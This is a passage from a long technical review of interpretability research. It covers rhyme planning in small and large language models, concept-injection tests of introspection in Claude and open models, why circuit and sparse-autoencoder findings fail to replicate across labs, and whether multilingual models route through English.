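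With the intervention, 38 of the 720 lines ended in the injected rhyme sound, compared with 21 without it. However, a line that starts with "around" may just repeat the word at the end. When Jacopin excluded every line containing the injected word, the count was zero with the intervention and 17 without it. Jacopin chose this recount after seeing the data, but five other ways of counting led to the same conclusion.

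### Patching the whole newline

All of these tests depended on finding the right features. Anthropic's researchers had found theirs by working backwards from a completed line. No tool existed for doing that with the open CLTs on a consumer graphics card, so Jacopin searched for features whose output vectors pointed towards rhyming words. This search favors features that make a model output a word immediately, and could miss a feature that stores the word for later.

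Activation patching avoids the problem because it needs no features. Jacopin wrote pairs of poems that differed only in the last word of the third line, which set a different rhyme in each poem. At the newline after that word, Jacopin replaced one poem's entire residual stream with the other's at every layer, then had Gemma 2 2B write the fourth line.

The rhyme switched in 11 of 1,260 lines with the patch, compared with 4 without it. The difference could be due to chance (p = 0.12), and the test could have detected a switching rate of 1.4%. The newline vectors of the paired poems differed, so the newline held some information about the word before it, but Gemma does not seem to have used that information to choose the rhyme.

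This is good evidence that Gemma 2 2B keeps no rhyme plan at the newline. Jacopin could run the test only on that model, because Llama 3.2 1B rarely rhymed on poems of this form. The result doesn't rule out a plan elsewhere, because the patch didn't include the last word of the third line, and attention heads can read from that position directly.

### Matching a curve is not matching a mechanism

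A graph of the effect at each position has the same shape for Haiku and the small models, a flat line with one spike. The meaning of the spike depends on the token where it occurs and what the model is doing there. In Haiku, the spike was at the newline, where features for the planned word were active. In the small models, it was next to the word the model was about to write, where a spike would appear even without planning. Jacopin therefore cautions that reproducing the curve doesn't amount to finding the same circuit.

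Both interventions were called suppression, but they did different things. In Haiku, the suppressed features were active at the newline, so turning them down removed something the model was computing. In Jacopin's tests, the features chosen for suppression were inactive at the final token, so setting them to a negative value only added a push in the opposite direction, without removing anything.

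The two are easy to confuse, and Jacopin had done so in an earlier paper, describing similar curves as a replication of the Haiku figure. The code for that paper also showed three rhyme features as active at the final token, with values of 0.98, 0.25 and 0.36, because it read activations from the wrong point inside the layer. At the correct point, all three values were exactly zero.

To reproduce the mechanism, a study would have to find the planned word represented at the newline, change the rhyme by intervening there, and show that the rest of the line adapts to the new ending. Two studies of larger models come closer to this.

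### Planning in larger open models

Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, studied five Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. The study is not fully independent of the original Haiku work, since Ameisen works at Anthropic and was an author of both. Hanna and Ameisen counted a model as planning only if its representation of a future word both caused it to say that word later (forward planning) and shaped the words leading up to it (backward planning). Suppose a model reading "The capital of Texas" already represents "Austin", and removing that representation stops it from saying "Austin" later. This is only forward planning, because the next word would be "is" whatever the capital was.

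The researchers' simplest test required planning just one word ahead. After "Someone who handles financial records is", a model should write "an" because "accountant" is coming. The smallest models always wrote "a". Only the 14-billion-parameter model chose "an" in more than 80% of the cases that called for it. Switching off features for the planned noun made the models do worse on these cases. Multiplying those features by five where a model had failed often corrected the article, but multiplying random features did not help.

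An "accountant" feature might also directly raise the probability of the word "an", which would make this a quirk of the vocabulary more than a plan. The researchers tested this by freezing all other features so that only the direct influence remained. The effect became much weaker, which suggests that most of it passes through later steps.

Rhyme was harder. The 14-billion-parameter model rhymed about 60% of the time, but its features suggest that it mostly looked up the rhyme late. It showed little sign of a plan when it began the second line, and near the end of that line it attended back to the end of the first to retrieve the sound it had to match. Changing the rhyme features at the end of the first line changed the final rhyme with about 40% accuracy in the larger models, so there was some forward planning.

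Hanna and Ameisen tested for backward planning by steering models towards a new rhyme and comparing the resulting second lines with those the models wrote normally. They removed the last word from each line and had the steered model fill it in. If the steered lines had been leading up to the new rhyme, the model should have reached it more often from those, but it did equally well from both. Jacopin cites their paper as having reproduced rhyme planning in Qwen3 with cross-layer transcoders, but it used simpler single-layer transcoders and found little backward planning in couplets.

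Maar and colleagues reached a more positive conclusion with a cheaper method. They tested 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, including Qwen3 models. For two rhyme sounds, such as "-ing" and "-ight", they averaged a model's activations at the end of lines with each sound and took the difference:

steering vector = 1.5 × (average for "-ight" − average for "-ing")

They added this vector at a single token, either the last word of the first line or the newline after it. Steering at the last word changed the rhyme in every model. In most models, the new rhyme appeared about as often as the model rhymed without steering.

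This doesn't by itself show planning, because a model that improvises by looking back at the first line when it needs a rhyme would also change its rhyme if that line's last word were changed. A more informative test is whether the earlier words of the second line also change to suit the new rhyme. After a first line ending in "wing", Gemma 2 9B normally wrote "Soaring above where true joy will sing". Steered towards "-ight", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light". The researchers deleted the first line and the final word of the second, then had the model complete what was left. It completed steered lines with the new rhyme about as often as it completed ordinary lines with their own rhyme.

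The two studies reached different conclusions about backward planning even though both tested Qwen3, probably largely because their tests differed. Hanna and Ameisen left the steering on while the model filled in the last word. This pushed the model towards the new rhyme whichever line it was completing, and could have hidden a modest effect of the line's wording. Maar and colleagues removed the first line, so the wording of the second was the only clue left, and even a slight lean towards the rhyme would count as evidence of backward planning.

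Both results are also consistent with a model that chooses its rhyme only a few words ahead. "Bathed in a golden" leads to "light", but "soaring above" would suit almost any ending. Hanna and Ameisen found a few features that prepared short phrases such as "in the night". In Gemma 2 9B, Maar and colleagues traced much of the steering effect to two attention heads, which mattered mostly towards the end of the line. This planning spans a shorter distance than Anthropic reported for Claude Haiku, which already represented the rhyme word before the line began.

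### Is it the size of the model or the quality of the tools?

Size is the most obvious explanation for the small models' failure. Jacopin estimates that they are a hundredth to a thousandth the size of Haiku, though Anthropic has not published Haiku's size. Hanna and Ameisen found that planning for "an" was more reliable in larger models. The newline results within the Gemma 2 family also fit this explanation, since steering at the newline had a strong effect in the 9B model but patching did nothing in the 2B model.

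But size isn't sufficient for newline steering to have a pronounced effect. Among the 23 models that Maar and colleagues tested, only Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B showed one, though Qwen3 32B is larger than both. Different model families may keep the same information at different positions, in which case a search confined to the newline would miss it.

Transcoder quality also matters. In Jacopin's tests, the effect size varied more with the CLT than with the model. Replacing one injected feature with another raised the effect in a single Qwen3 model from 3.5 times the baseline to 33,860 times. A team that had tried only the weaker feature would have reported almost no effect. Transcoder quality could explain weak results in the Qwen3 tests, but not the patching result on Gemma 2 2B, which involved no transcoder. Running the same patching test on Gemma 2 9B would separate the two explanations,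 because only the model would change.

Simple steering vectors also have problems. Jacopin tried the Maar method on three models and found that the vectors' lengths ranged from 4 to 116, so multiplying them all by 1.5 steered the models with very different strengths. Steering halved the rhyme rate in Llama 3.2 3B, from 60% to 30%, but raised it in Gemma 2 2B. This was a fairly loose replication, because Jacopin used a fixed layer about 80% of the way through each network, while Maar and colleagues had picked the most effective layer for each pair of rhymes.

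### Injecting a concept into Claude

Introspection is harder to test than rhyme planning because a model's training data is full of people describing their thoughts, so the model can describe its own without having access to them. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, addresses this by putting a known concept into the model and checking whether its answers change.

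In one example, Lindsey recorded Claude Opus 4.1's activations on a prompt written in capital letters and subtracted its activations on a control prompt to get a vector for "all caps". Lindsey then told the model that researchers might inject thoughts into its activations, and asked whether it detected one and what it was about. Lindsey added the vector to the residual stream from just before the question until the end of the answer. The model answered that it noticed an injected thought, and connected it with loudness or shouting.

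Opus 4 and 4.1 detected and named the injected concept about 20% of the time at the best injection strength and the best layer, which was about two-thirds of the way through the network. Without an injection, none of the production models gave a false alarm in 100 trials. The true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 3%, but that is far below 20%. Lindsey still calls the ability highly unreliable.

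As in other steering tests, naming the injected concept proves little by itself. The stronger evidence is that the model answered yes before it had written anything from which it could have worked out the concept. Lindsey's stricter condition is that the answer should come from an internal representation of *having* the thought and not just from a tendency to say a word. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* offers only indirect evidence that the model meets this condition, and acknowledges this limitation.

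### Nothing in Llama, a faint signal in Qwen

An independent researcher repeated the test on Llama 3.1 405B, one of the largest open models, and got no successes in 400 trials and no false alarms in 80 control trials. The researcher tried two of Lindsey's concepts, "love" and "all caps", at five strengths. At low strengths, Llama wrote normally and did not mention the concept. At high strengths, it named the concept but wrote nonsense. Opus had a range in between where it could name the concept and still write normally. The researcher tried finer steps in strength and several other layers but found no such range in Llama.

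The test was large enough to detect a success rate like Opus's. Each strength had 80 trials, so a model that matched Opus at just one strength should have produced about 16 successes. But the researcher tested only two concepts and, to save money, used a compressed version of the model with less precise numbers. Either choice could have hidden an effect.

*Latent Introspection* (2026) found a signal in a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model with a more lenient measure. When asked whether it detected an injection, Qwen almost always answered no. But the injection slightly raised the score of "yes" relative to "no", and the logit lens showed a clearer detection signal in earlier layers that faded in the last few. The Llama test scored only written answers, so it could not have detected a shift like this.

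When the prompt included an accurate explanation of how a model might introspect, Qwen's sensitivity to injections rose from 0.3% to 39.9%, while false alarms rose by only 0.6%. With this explanation, the information in the model's answers about which of nine concepts the researchers had injected also rose from 0.61 to 1.05 bits. Perfect identification of nine equally common concepts would give about 3.17 bits.

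However, the explanation didn't have to be accurate. *Latent introspection and other open source introspection* reports that vague, poetic and mechanically wrong descriptions produced similar shifts. The prompt may have made the model more likely to report something it had detected. It may also have made any disturbance more likely to trigger a "yes".

### Introspection, or just a disturbed model?

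Suppose a model is asked whether it detects an injected concept, and it gives "no" a probability of 99% and "yes" 1%. Almost anything that makes it less certain will raise the probability of "yes", including an injection it hasn't detected. A low false-alarm rate doesn't rule this out, because false alarms are measured on trials with no injection. The right control is to inject the same concept and ask an unrelated question, such as whether the Moon is made of cheese. If the probability of "yes" rises just as much there, the injection is changing the model's answers in general.

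*Introspection or entropy?* applies this control to open models and argues that they fail to meet the conditions for introspection. *Feeling the Strength but Not the Source* (2025) also asks whether apparent successes in Llama 3.1 8B come from a shift in the model's outputs. This objection is most serious for the Qwen result, which depends on small changes in the scores. It applies less directly to the Opus result, where the output was an outright "yes" that named the concept. But a general push towards "yes", combined with one towards words about shouting, could produce the right answer without introspection.

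Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) raise a different objection in *Can LLMs Introspect?*. A model might detect that something is wrong without knowing that the problem lies in its own activations. They compared changes to a model's internal state with changes to its input and found that models couldn't reliably tell the two apart. This suggests that the models were detecting anomalies in general. That ability would still be interesting, and perhaps useful for monitoring, but it isn't the same as a model observing its own thoughts.

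Researchers who find the Claude results more convincing point to post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Lindsey found that some older Claude models were reluctant to take part and that versions trained not to refuse did better. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, by Macar, Yang and colleagues including Lindsey, found that detection was strongest when the model answered as its trained assistant character. Removing the directions associated with refusal raised detection from 10.8% to 63.8%, and false alarms from 0% to 7.3%. On this account, a model may detect an injection but have learned to deny having thoughts. This would explain why Qwen's signal fades in the last layers, and perhaps why Llama reported nothing.

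The researcher who tested Llama tentatively concludes that the ability to pass Lindsey's test comes from Anthropic's particular post-training in its largest models. The null result counts against the idea that any large post-trained model will pass. But it can't separate the effect of training from that of size, because Anthropic doesn't disclose how large Opus is.

The broadest comparison so far is Shiller's *LLM Introspection* (2026), written for Eleos AI Research, a nonprofit that studies AI welfare. Shiller reran the existing experiments on a wide range of models, examined how often models' self-descriptions lead them to deny having mental states, and tested how much of the results could be explained without introspection. Shiller calls the overall picture "fairly messy" but concludes that other factors can explain much of what looks like introspection, which generally weakens the case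 for it.

That conclusion does not refute the result on Opus, which remains the best candidate for introspection, though outsiders can't inspect it. But Shiller argues that if open models can produce similar answers without introspecting, researchers with access to Claude need to demonstrate that Claude is different. They could start by running the unrelated-question control on Opus at the same layer and strength that gave the 20% detection rate.

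## Why do two labs get different results?

A finding from Claude may fail to appear in Llama or Qwen because the models differ, but the second lab has usually also trained its own dictionary, chosen its own intervention strength, written new prompts and scored the output in its own way. Either lab may have made a software error, and with a few dozen trials two labs can get different figures by chance. Most replication attempts change several of these factors at once, so they can't show which one mattered. A smaller group of studies has held most of them fixed and varied the rest, nearly always on small open models.

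### The same circuit, scored in different ways

A circuit is a set of model components, with the connections between them, that researchers believe performs some task. The most studied circuit in a language model handles sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for", where the next word should be "Mary". Kevin Wang and colleagues described it in GPT-2 small in 2023. To test it, they ablated everything outside the circuit and measured how much of the model's preference for the right name survived:

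faithfulness = (score of "Mary" − score of "John", circuit only) ÷ (same difference, full model) × 100%

Wang's team got a faithfulness score of 87% by replacing the outputs of whole components with averages taken over similar sentences. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) kept the same model, circuit and task but varied the ablation. Cutting individual connections instead of whole components gave much higher scores, with a median well over 100%, meaning that the circuit alone preferred the right name more strongly than the full model did. Using activations from a single other sentence instead of an average lowered the score, and the drop was clear for whole components. Ablating at every token position, rather than only those the circuit specified, also lowered it. Averaging over more sentences raised it.

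Miller and colleagues list six decisions a researcher has to make when ablating. No two of the seven earlier papers they reviewed used the same combination of choices, and none of those choices is obviously wrong.

The order of averaging also affects the result. Suppose the full model scores the right name above the wrong one by 4 on one prompt and by 1 on another, while the circuit alone gives differences of 3 and 2. Averaging the differences first gives 2.5 ÷ 2.5, or 100%. Calculating a percentage for each prompt first gives 75% and 200%, which average 137.5%. Wang's team averaged the differences first. When Miller and colleagues calculated the percentages first, the circuit's result rose substantially, and a few individual prompts gave percentages in the tens of thousands.

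Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, argue that such extreme scores are largely harmless. They tend to occur on prompts where the full model shows little effect, so the formula divides by a very small number. If so, one lab could report a terrible circuit and another a good one without disagreeing about what happens inside the model. Small denominators are a less convincing explanation for the ordinary spread, though. In Miller's tests, scores for the middle half of the prompts could span 50 percentage points.

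Nobody knows the true circuit in a trained model, so Miller and colleagues also used tiny transformers compiled from known programs. One of them computes the proportion of characters so far that are x's. It has a connection that carries only token positions, which are the same for every input. Replacing the activations on that connection with those from another input therefore changes nothing and makes the connection look unnecessary, whereas setting them to zero removes the position information and makes it look essential.

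An earlier study graded three automatic circuit-finding methods on such models and found that all fell short. Its answer key was based on setting activations to zero, while the methods replaced activations with those from other inputs or approximated doing so. When Miller and colleagues changed the key to use the same type of ablation as the methods, all three could recover the circuits perfectly. Two labs can therefore disagree about whether a connection belongs to a circuit and both be right, because the choice of ablation partly determines what the task is.

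### Prompts, samples and luck

*Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2025) treats a circuit as an estimate, like an average from a survey. The team calculated the exact effect of every connection in GPT-2 small on each John-and-Mary prompt. The effects varied widely from prompt to prompt, even though the same generator had produced all the prompts. The fast approximations most researchers use added more noise. The team then drew 100 new samples from each dataset and searched for the circuit again each time, in GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama 3.2 1B. The circuits were unstable under resampling and nearly every other change the team tried.

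Two labs can get different results because their samples differ or because their analysts chose different settings. A larger dataset should reduce sampling error, but it won't reduce the variation caused by different settings.

Better arithmetic can also reduce sampling error. The standard fast method moves the input in small steps from an altered prompt to the original one. It scores a connection by multiplying the activation's total change by the average gradient, which is how strongly the output responds to that activation. The alternative from Wu and colleagues multiplies the gradient at each step by the change during that step:

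standard score = (total change ÷ number of steps) × sum of gradients

new score = sum of (gradient at each step × change during that step)

Suppose an activation doesn't change during the first of two steps and rises by 2 during the second, and the gradients are 5 and 1. The standard score is (2 ÷ 2) × (5 + 1) = 6, and the new one is 5 × 0 + 1 × 2 = 2. The standard score includes the gradient from the first step, even though the activation wasn't changing then. Wu and colleagues drew four samples of 1,000 prompts from the same set and measured the overlap between the resulting circuits, meaning the connections they shared as a fraction of all the connections in either. The overlaps with the new method were at least as high as those with the standard one.

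Two labs can get different results because they word their prompts differently. Wu and colleagues took 1,000 sentences that test whether GPT-2 small makes verbs agree with their subjects, and found a circuit for each sentence. The circuits fell into two groups according to the sentence template, with heavy overlap within each group and almost none between them. Two labs that write their own prompts could therefore each find a real circuit but miss the other's. Wu and colleagues conclude that a complete circuit for a task may be unattainable, since people can phrase a task in endless ways. That goes some way beyond their evidence on templates, which comes from two small models and three simple tasks, but the pattern appeared in every combination of model and task they tried.

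Plain sampling error can also look like a failed replication. If a concept swap works in 30 of 50 trials at one lab and 23 of 50 at another, the gap is 14 percentage points. The standard error of that gap is

√(0.60 × 0.40 ÷ 50 + 0.46 × 0.54 ÷ 50) ≈ 0.099

or about 10 points. Gaps of this size are common when there is no real difference at all.

### A replication that held on the original models

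In 2024, Ortu and colleagues studied how language models respond when a prompt contradicts a fact they learned in training. A typical prompt was "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by". The model can copy "Google" from the prompt or recall "Apple". They reported that a few attention heads largely determine which word the model produces, mainly by promoting or suppressing the copied word. In GPT-2 small, multiplying two of these heads' attention to the false word by five raised the share of true answers from 4% to 50%.

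In *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"*, Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues (2025) repeated the work on the original models, GPT-2 small and Pythia 6.9B, and found errors in the datasets and some of the code. The original team had said that its datasets contained only facts the models got right without the false statement, but GPT-2 small got 5,179 of its 10,000 right, and Pythia 9,137. The main findings still held after Dotsinski and colleagues corrected the errors. On Pythia, however, neither team's results supported the claim that the model stores the fact at the position of the subject ("iPhone").

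The replicators then moved to Llama 3.1 8B. Its heads seemed much less specialised, and intervening on the most influential ones raised the share of true answers only from 15% to 22%. The models may really differ. But the team had picked the heads with the logit lens, and about half of the score for each answer appeared only in Llama's last layer, which suggests the lens was missing something. Changing the model may also have changed how well the lens worked, so the experiment can't distinguish between the two explanations.

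Their prompt experiments are easier to interpret because the model stayed the same. On GPT-2 small, they replaced the repeated sentence with the question "What company developed iPhone?" True answers rose from 5% to about 50% without any intervention on the heads, roughly the rate the intervention had achieved with the original wording. Repeating the sentence word for word had encouraged the model to copy.

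Subject matter also had a large effect. Over half of the GPT-2 prompts concerned vehicles or computers, and most of those were about who made a product whose name contained the answer, such as "Honda Aviator" or "Microsoft Office 2007". That would explain why the fact seemed to be located at the subject's position. When the team sorted the prompts by topic, the intervention made true answers more common than false ones in only three categories, all related to vehicles, electronics or telecoms. A second lab that wrote its prompts about films would probably have reported a failure on the same model.

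### Do two dictionaries contain the same features?

Labs that use sparse autoencoders (SAEs) can also get different results because training starts from random weights. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained pairs of SAEs that differed only in random seed. They paired up the features of the two SAEs to make the overall similarity as high as possible, and counted a feature as shared if its cosine similarity with its partner was at least 0.7. The SAEs shared 42% of their features on Pythia 160M, where each had 32,768 features, and 30% on Llama 3 8B, where each had 131,000. When Paulo and Belrose trained nine SAEs on Pythia, about 35% of the features in a typical one had no match in any of the other eight.

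Larger dictionaries matched each other less well, though longer training improved the match. Some of the unmatched features had clear, accurate descriptions, so not all of them were meaningless. Paulo and Belrose also learned that Google DeepMind had used a single seed for every SAE in its public Gemma Scope collection, so those dictionaries may look more alike than independently trained ones would.

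In one reply to these figures, *Position* (2025), which urges the field to prioritize consistent features, reports a consistency score of 0.80 for SAEs on language-model activations, given suitable design choices. The score is an average correlation between dictionaries, so it doesn't mean that they shared 80% of their features.

The other reply is that the unshared features matter less than they seem to. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs, each with 16,384 features, on one layer of GPT-2. They called a feature stable if it reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs and unstable if it reappeared in at most 5%. About 52% of features were stable and 10% were unstable. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of runs, which is the figure most comparable to Paulo and Belrose's 42% and 30%. The higher figure is not surprising,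 since these dictionaries were smaller and the matching rule was looser.

The type of SAE made a large difference:

| SAE type | Features active per token | Variance explained | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with a sparsity penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| Hierarchical TopK | 64 | 87.6% | 71.6% | 2.8% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |

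TopK SAEs keep a fixed number of the most active features for each token. At this level of sparsity, they reproduced the activations best, but their features differed most from one SAE to another. The share of unstable features fell with longer training but levelled off at around 8%.

Gerasimov and colleagues found that removing unstable features did little damage to the reconstruction or the model's predictions, even when they removed four times as many unstable features as stable ones. The unstable features also tended to respond to spelling. Automatic descriptions mentioned a substring for 38.9% of them, compared with 11.3% of the stable ones. Anyone tracing a word across its spellings is therefore working with the kind of feature least likely to appear in another lab's dictionary.

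Individual unstable features rarely reappeared, but the region of activation space they covered did. SAEs with different seeds seem to divide the same region into different features. To check that this could happen, Gerasimov and colleagues built artificial data with 80 features in general positions in a 32-dimensional space and another 20 in a shared plane. SAEs with different seeds recovered nearly all of the 80, but any given feature from the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time. This shows that the explanation can work, though the researchers caution that it may not cover every unstable feature in a real model.

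Attribution graphs can also differ because two SAEs select different features on the same text. Li (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, trained TopK SAEs with six seeds on Pythia-70M and tried to rebuild one SAE's graph from another's, writing each feature as a mixture of a few of the other's. This recovered 85% of the graph when all of the second SAE's features were available, but 47% when Li allowed only those it had selected on that text. Most of the loss came from features that had just missed selection. These SAEs keep 32 features at a time, so a feature ranked 31st in one and 33rd in the other appears in the first graph but not the second. Using the same seed wouldn't have solved this, because two SAEs with identical starting weights lost nearly as much when they saw the training data in a different order.

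Li also shows that the choice of metric can reverse a conclusion. A standard attribution graph keeps the selection of features fixed after an intervention, while Li's alternative selects them again. When one feature was set to zero, this cut the typical error in predicting the next layer's features from 0.739 to 0.121. But on a subject–verb agreement task, the new graph's error in predicting how the model's *output* would change was almost twice the standard graph's, 0.285 against 0.146. Two labs could therefore disagree about which graph is better if one scored features and the other scored outputs.

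### Would a random network pass the same test?

Agreement between labs is not proof either, because a flawed test can give the same wrong answer in every lab. For example, the sentiment probe worked on a randomised BERT, and any lab that compared its own probe with guessing would have replicated that result.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proposes a better comparison. The researcher runs the whole method on the trained network and then on many copies with random weights, and calculates

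p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as well) ÷ (1 + number of random networks)

With 20 random networks, the lowest possible p-value is 1/21, or about 0.048, so a finding has to beat all 20 to pass the usual 5% threshold.

Some standard results failed the test. Probes for sentiment beat guessing by a wide margin at every layer of the trained BERT, but at no layer were they statistically distinguishable from probes on the random copies. Probes for parts of speech passed only in the middle layers. In Pythia-160M, a probe for the latitude and longitude of place names clearly beat the random baseline by the final layers. That comparison was stricter because the researchers randomised only the layers above the trained word embeddings, which already contain some geography.

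Gerasimov and colleagues ran a similar control for SAEs. Dictionaries trained on a random GPT-2 could still score highly on the quality of their automatic descriptions, but most of their features did not reappear across seeds. A plausible description is therefore weak evidence that a feature reflects anything the model has learned. Reappearance across seeds is better evidence, at least in this comparison.

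*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls beating a random network "a very low bar", and a finding that clears it may not be the only explanation of the model's behavior. If either of two circuits in a model is enough to produce the answer, one lab may find the first and another the second, and both circuits will pass the usual tests.

### What would count as the same mechanism?

Before deciding that a replication failed, the labs need to agree on what should have matched. Trott, in *Generalizability in LLM-ology, revisited*, imagines a researcher who finds two attention heads in layer 4 of Pythia-14M that attach adjectives to their nouns. The heads' numbers within the layer are arbitrary, so nobody should expect the same numbers in another model. Trott proposes five other respects in which a mechanism could correspond:

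| Axis | What would match in the second model |
|---|---|
| Functional | Removing the heads damages the same ability |
| Developmental | The heads appear after a similar amount of training |
| Positional | They lie at a similar depth, counted in layers or as a fraction of the network |
| Relational | They connect to the same kinds of component, such as heads that look at the previous token |
| Configurational | Their weights occupy a similar region of the space of possible weights |

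Trott tested some of these on a very simple mechanism, heads that attend to the token immediately before, using Pythia models of four sizes, from 14 to 410 million parameters, with nine random seeds each. The heads emerged at about the same point in training in all the models, after about 1,000 steps or 2 billion tokens. In larger models they appeared somewhat earlier, developed faster and became more specialised. Their position varied more than their timing, even between seeds of the same model. Trott measured only where the heads attended and did not intervene on them, so their function is an assumption. Nearly any language model would benefit from such heads, so this is close to a best case for agreement.

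In the rhyme experiments, the open models that Maar and colleagues steered partly matched Claude 3.5 Haiku in function, but only two of them matched it in position, at the newline. Whether that counts as a successful replication depends on whether Anthropic's claim was about function or position.

These comparisons also show how little anyone knows about some properties of the model. Trott's design isolates the random seed and, roughly, size. For post-training, the best evidence so far is that Claude versions trained not to refuse did better on Lindsey's introspection test, but that compares only one company's models. When two labs' models differ in size, data and post-training at once, attributing different results to "the model" doesn't identify which of these differences caused them.

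### Which claims can travel?

Joshi and colleagues argue that how far a finding generalizes depends on causal assumptions that researchers usually leave unstated. They ask researchers to state the estimand (the exact quantity the study sets out to measure), the class of interventions the study allows, and the equivalence class (the set of explanations that fit the evidence equally well).

Labs can resolve some disagreements by stating their estimand, the quantity they are trying to estimate. If one lab can decode refusal from a layer and another finds that steering there changes nothing, both can be right, because they measured different things. A third lab might ask whether a particular jailbreak would have failed if the activation had been different. Average effects over many prompts don't settle that question, because it is a counterfactual about a single case.

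Many different dictionaries can reconstruct the same activations about equally well, so a second lab that trains an SAE may find different features. Joshi and colleagues point out that this matters more for some purposes than for others. Steering may need only the right subspace, while editing a single piece of knowledge requires the right individual element. If Gerasimov and colleagues are right about shared subspaces, two labs with mismatched features might steer a model equally well and still disagree about what each feature means.

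Joshi and colleagues examined 186 claims in 50 interpretability papers to see how often papers go beyond their evidence. About half the claims could be read as stronger than the method supported, such as a claim that a component "encodes" a concept when the experiment measured only an average effect. The count depends on how one reads verbs like "encodes", and Joshi and colleagues attribute the mismatch more to the field's unsettled vocabulary than to unreliable findings.

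To reason about whether a finding from one setting applies in another, Joshi and colleagues use transportability, a branch of causal inference that works out when an effect measured in one population will hold in a different one. The answer depends on which parts of the causal system the two populations share. For language models, most of this work is still to be done. They list as an open question whether such criteria can predict, before anyone edits a model, which prompts the edit will carry over to. Predicting which models a finding will carry over to is presumably harder. Their framework is already useful for spotting claims that were never in conflict, but it can't yet replace running the experiment.

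### Finding the cause of a disagreement

The most informative experiment tests each tool on each model. Suppose lab A found a "dog" direction in model M with a lens, and lab B failed to find one in model N with an SAE. Either the model or the tool could explain the difference. Running the SAE on M and the lens on N can separate these explanations. If both tools succeed on M and fail on N, the likely cause is the model. If the lens succeeds on both models and the SAE fails on both, the likely cause is the tool. If only the SAE on N fails, the problem may be that particular SAE, and lab B should train several more with different seeds before considering other causes. Jacopin's rhyme study did part of this by testing several combinations of model and transcoder.

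An SAE has to be trained separately for each model, so using "the same tool" on models M and N means using only the same training recipe, and one that suits M may work badly on N. It helps if one of the tools, such as activation patching, requires no training.

The other causes call for changing one thing at a time, starting with the cheapest:

| Suspected cause | What to change | Result that would implicate it |
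|---|---|---|
| Metric | Score the saved outputs with both labs' formulas | The disagreement disappears without another run |
| Software error | Rerun the original code, then rewrite it independently | The two programs disagree on the same model and data |
| Chance | Repeat with fresh samples of prompts and new seeds | The labs differ no more than the repeats do |
| Prompts | Exchange the labs' prompt sets | The result follows the prompts |
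| Intervention | Vary the strength, position and type of ablation | The effect appears at one lab's settings and not at the other's |
| Tool | Use both tools on both models | The result follows the tool |
| Model | Use both tools on both models | The result follows the model |

Each run should include a network with randomised weights as a control. If the "dog" direction shows up just as clearly in that network, the labs' disagreement is about an artefact rather than something the model learned.

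The labs should write down the right-hand column, with numbers, before they start, because with seven possible causes someone can explain almost any pattern afterwards. For instance, they might agree that a success rate below 40% on N with both tools, and above 70% on M with both, will count as a difference between the models, and anything in between as unresolved.

Changing one factor at a time can still miss causes that work together. When Dotsinski and colleagues replaced "Redefine" with other opening words, the share of true answers from GPT-2 small ranged only from 2% to 6%. When they also modified the attention heads, the share ranged from 31% to 50% across the same words. A lab that had tested the wording without the intervention would have concluded that the wording hardly mattered. When two factors seem likely to interact, testing every combination is worthwhile, even though it multiplies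 the number of runs.

If M is a closed model such as Claude, outsiders can fill in only N's half of the grid. They can show that a second tool also fails on N, but only M's developer can run that tool on M.

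## Do models think in English, or do the measurements favour English?

When a language model reads or writes French or Chinese, a lens applied to its middle layers often outputs English words. This is popularly taken to mean that models "think in English", but the same result could appear if the concepts in those layers belonged to no language. A lens can only output tokens from the model's vocabulary, and several properties of that vocabulary can favour English tokens.

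### English words inside other languages

Chris Wendler and colleagues started the current debate in 2024 with *Do Llamas Work in English?*. They studied Llama 2, which Meta trained mostly on English text, using questions whose answers they knew in several languages. At each layer, they applied the logit lens just before the answer and added up the probabilities of all the tokens that could begin the answer in a given language. They found signs that the model passed through English before answering in another language.

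Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025), in *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?*, moved from single words to whole sentences in French, German, Dutch and Mandarin. When Llama 3.1 70B continued a French sentence about a boat, the logit lens showed "water", "lake" and "sun" where the model went on to write "eau", "lac" and "soleil", but small grammatical words such as "du" and "le" did not appear in English first. In a Dutch sentence, "growing" appeared several tokens before the model wrote the Dutch equivalent, "kweken".

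They then had four open models write 720 sentences each and checked whether the English equivalent of each word appeared in the lens. These are the results for Mandarin:

| Model | Languages its makers list | Mandarin words with an English match |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 27B | 1 | 71% |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 5 | 69% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 8 | 55% |
| Aya 23 35B | 23 | 41% |

The models' order suggests that those trained on more languages depend less on English. Schut and colleagues also suggest that larger models may need English less, but Aya had the lowest rate despite being half the size of Llama. In the European languages, some matches don't show that a model used English, because a word such as "water" is spelled the same in Dutch and English.

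In their second experiment, Schut and colleagues built steering vectors for each of 72 topic words, using sentences in each of five languages, the four above and English. They then used the vectors to try to make the models write about the topic in a chosen language. A sentence counted as a success if it contained the target word and stayed coherent. English vectors generally worked best, even better than vectors built from the language the model was writing in. They conclude that the models choose their content words in a space centred on English.

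Steering is better evidence than the word lists because it doesn't depend on which tokens rank highest, but it may also favour English. At a fixed strength, a longer vector has a larger effect, as in Jacopin's rhyme tests, and the English vectors may have been longer. They might also be less noisy because the models were trained on more English. Either difference could make the English vectors steer better even if the model's concepts aren't in English.

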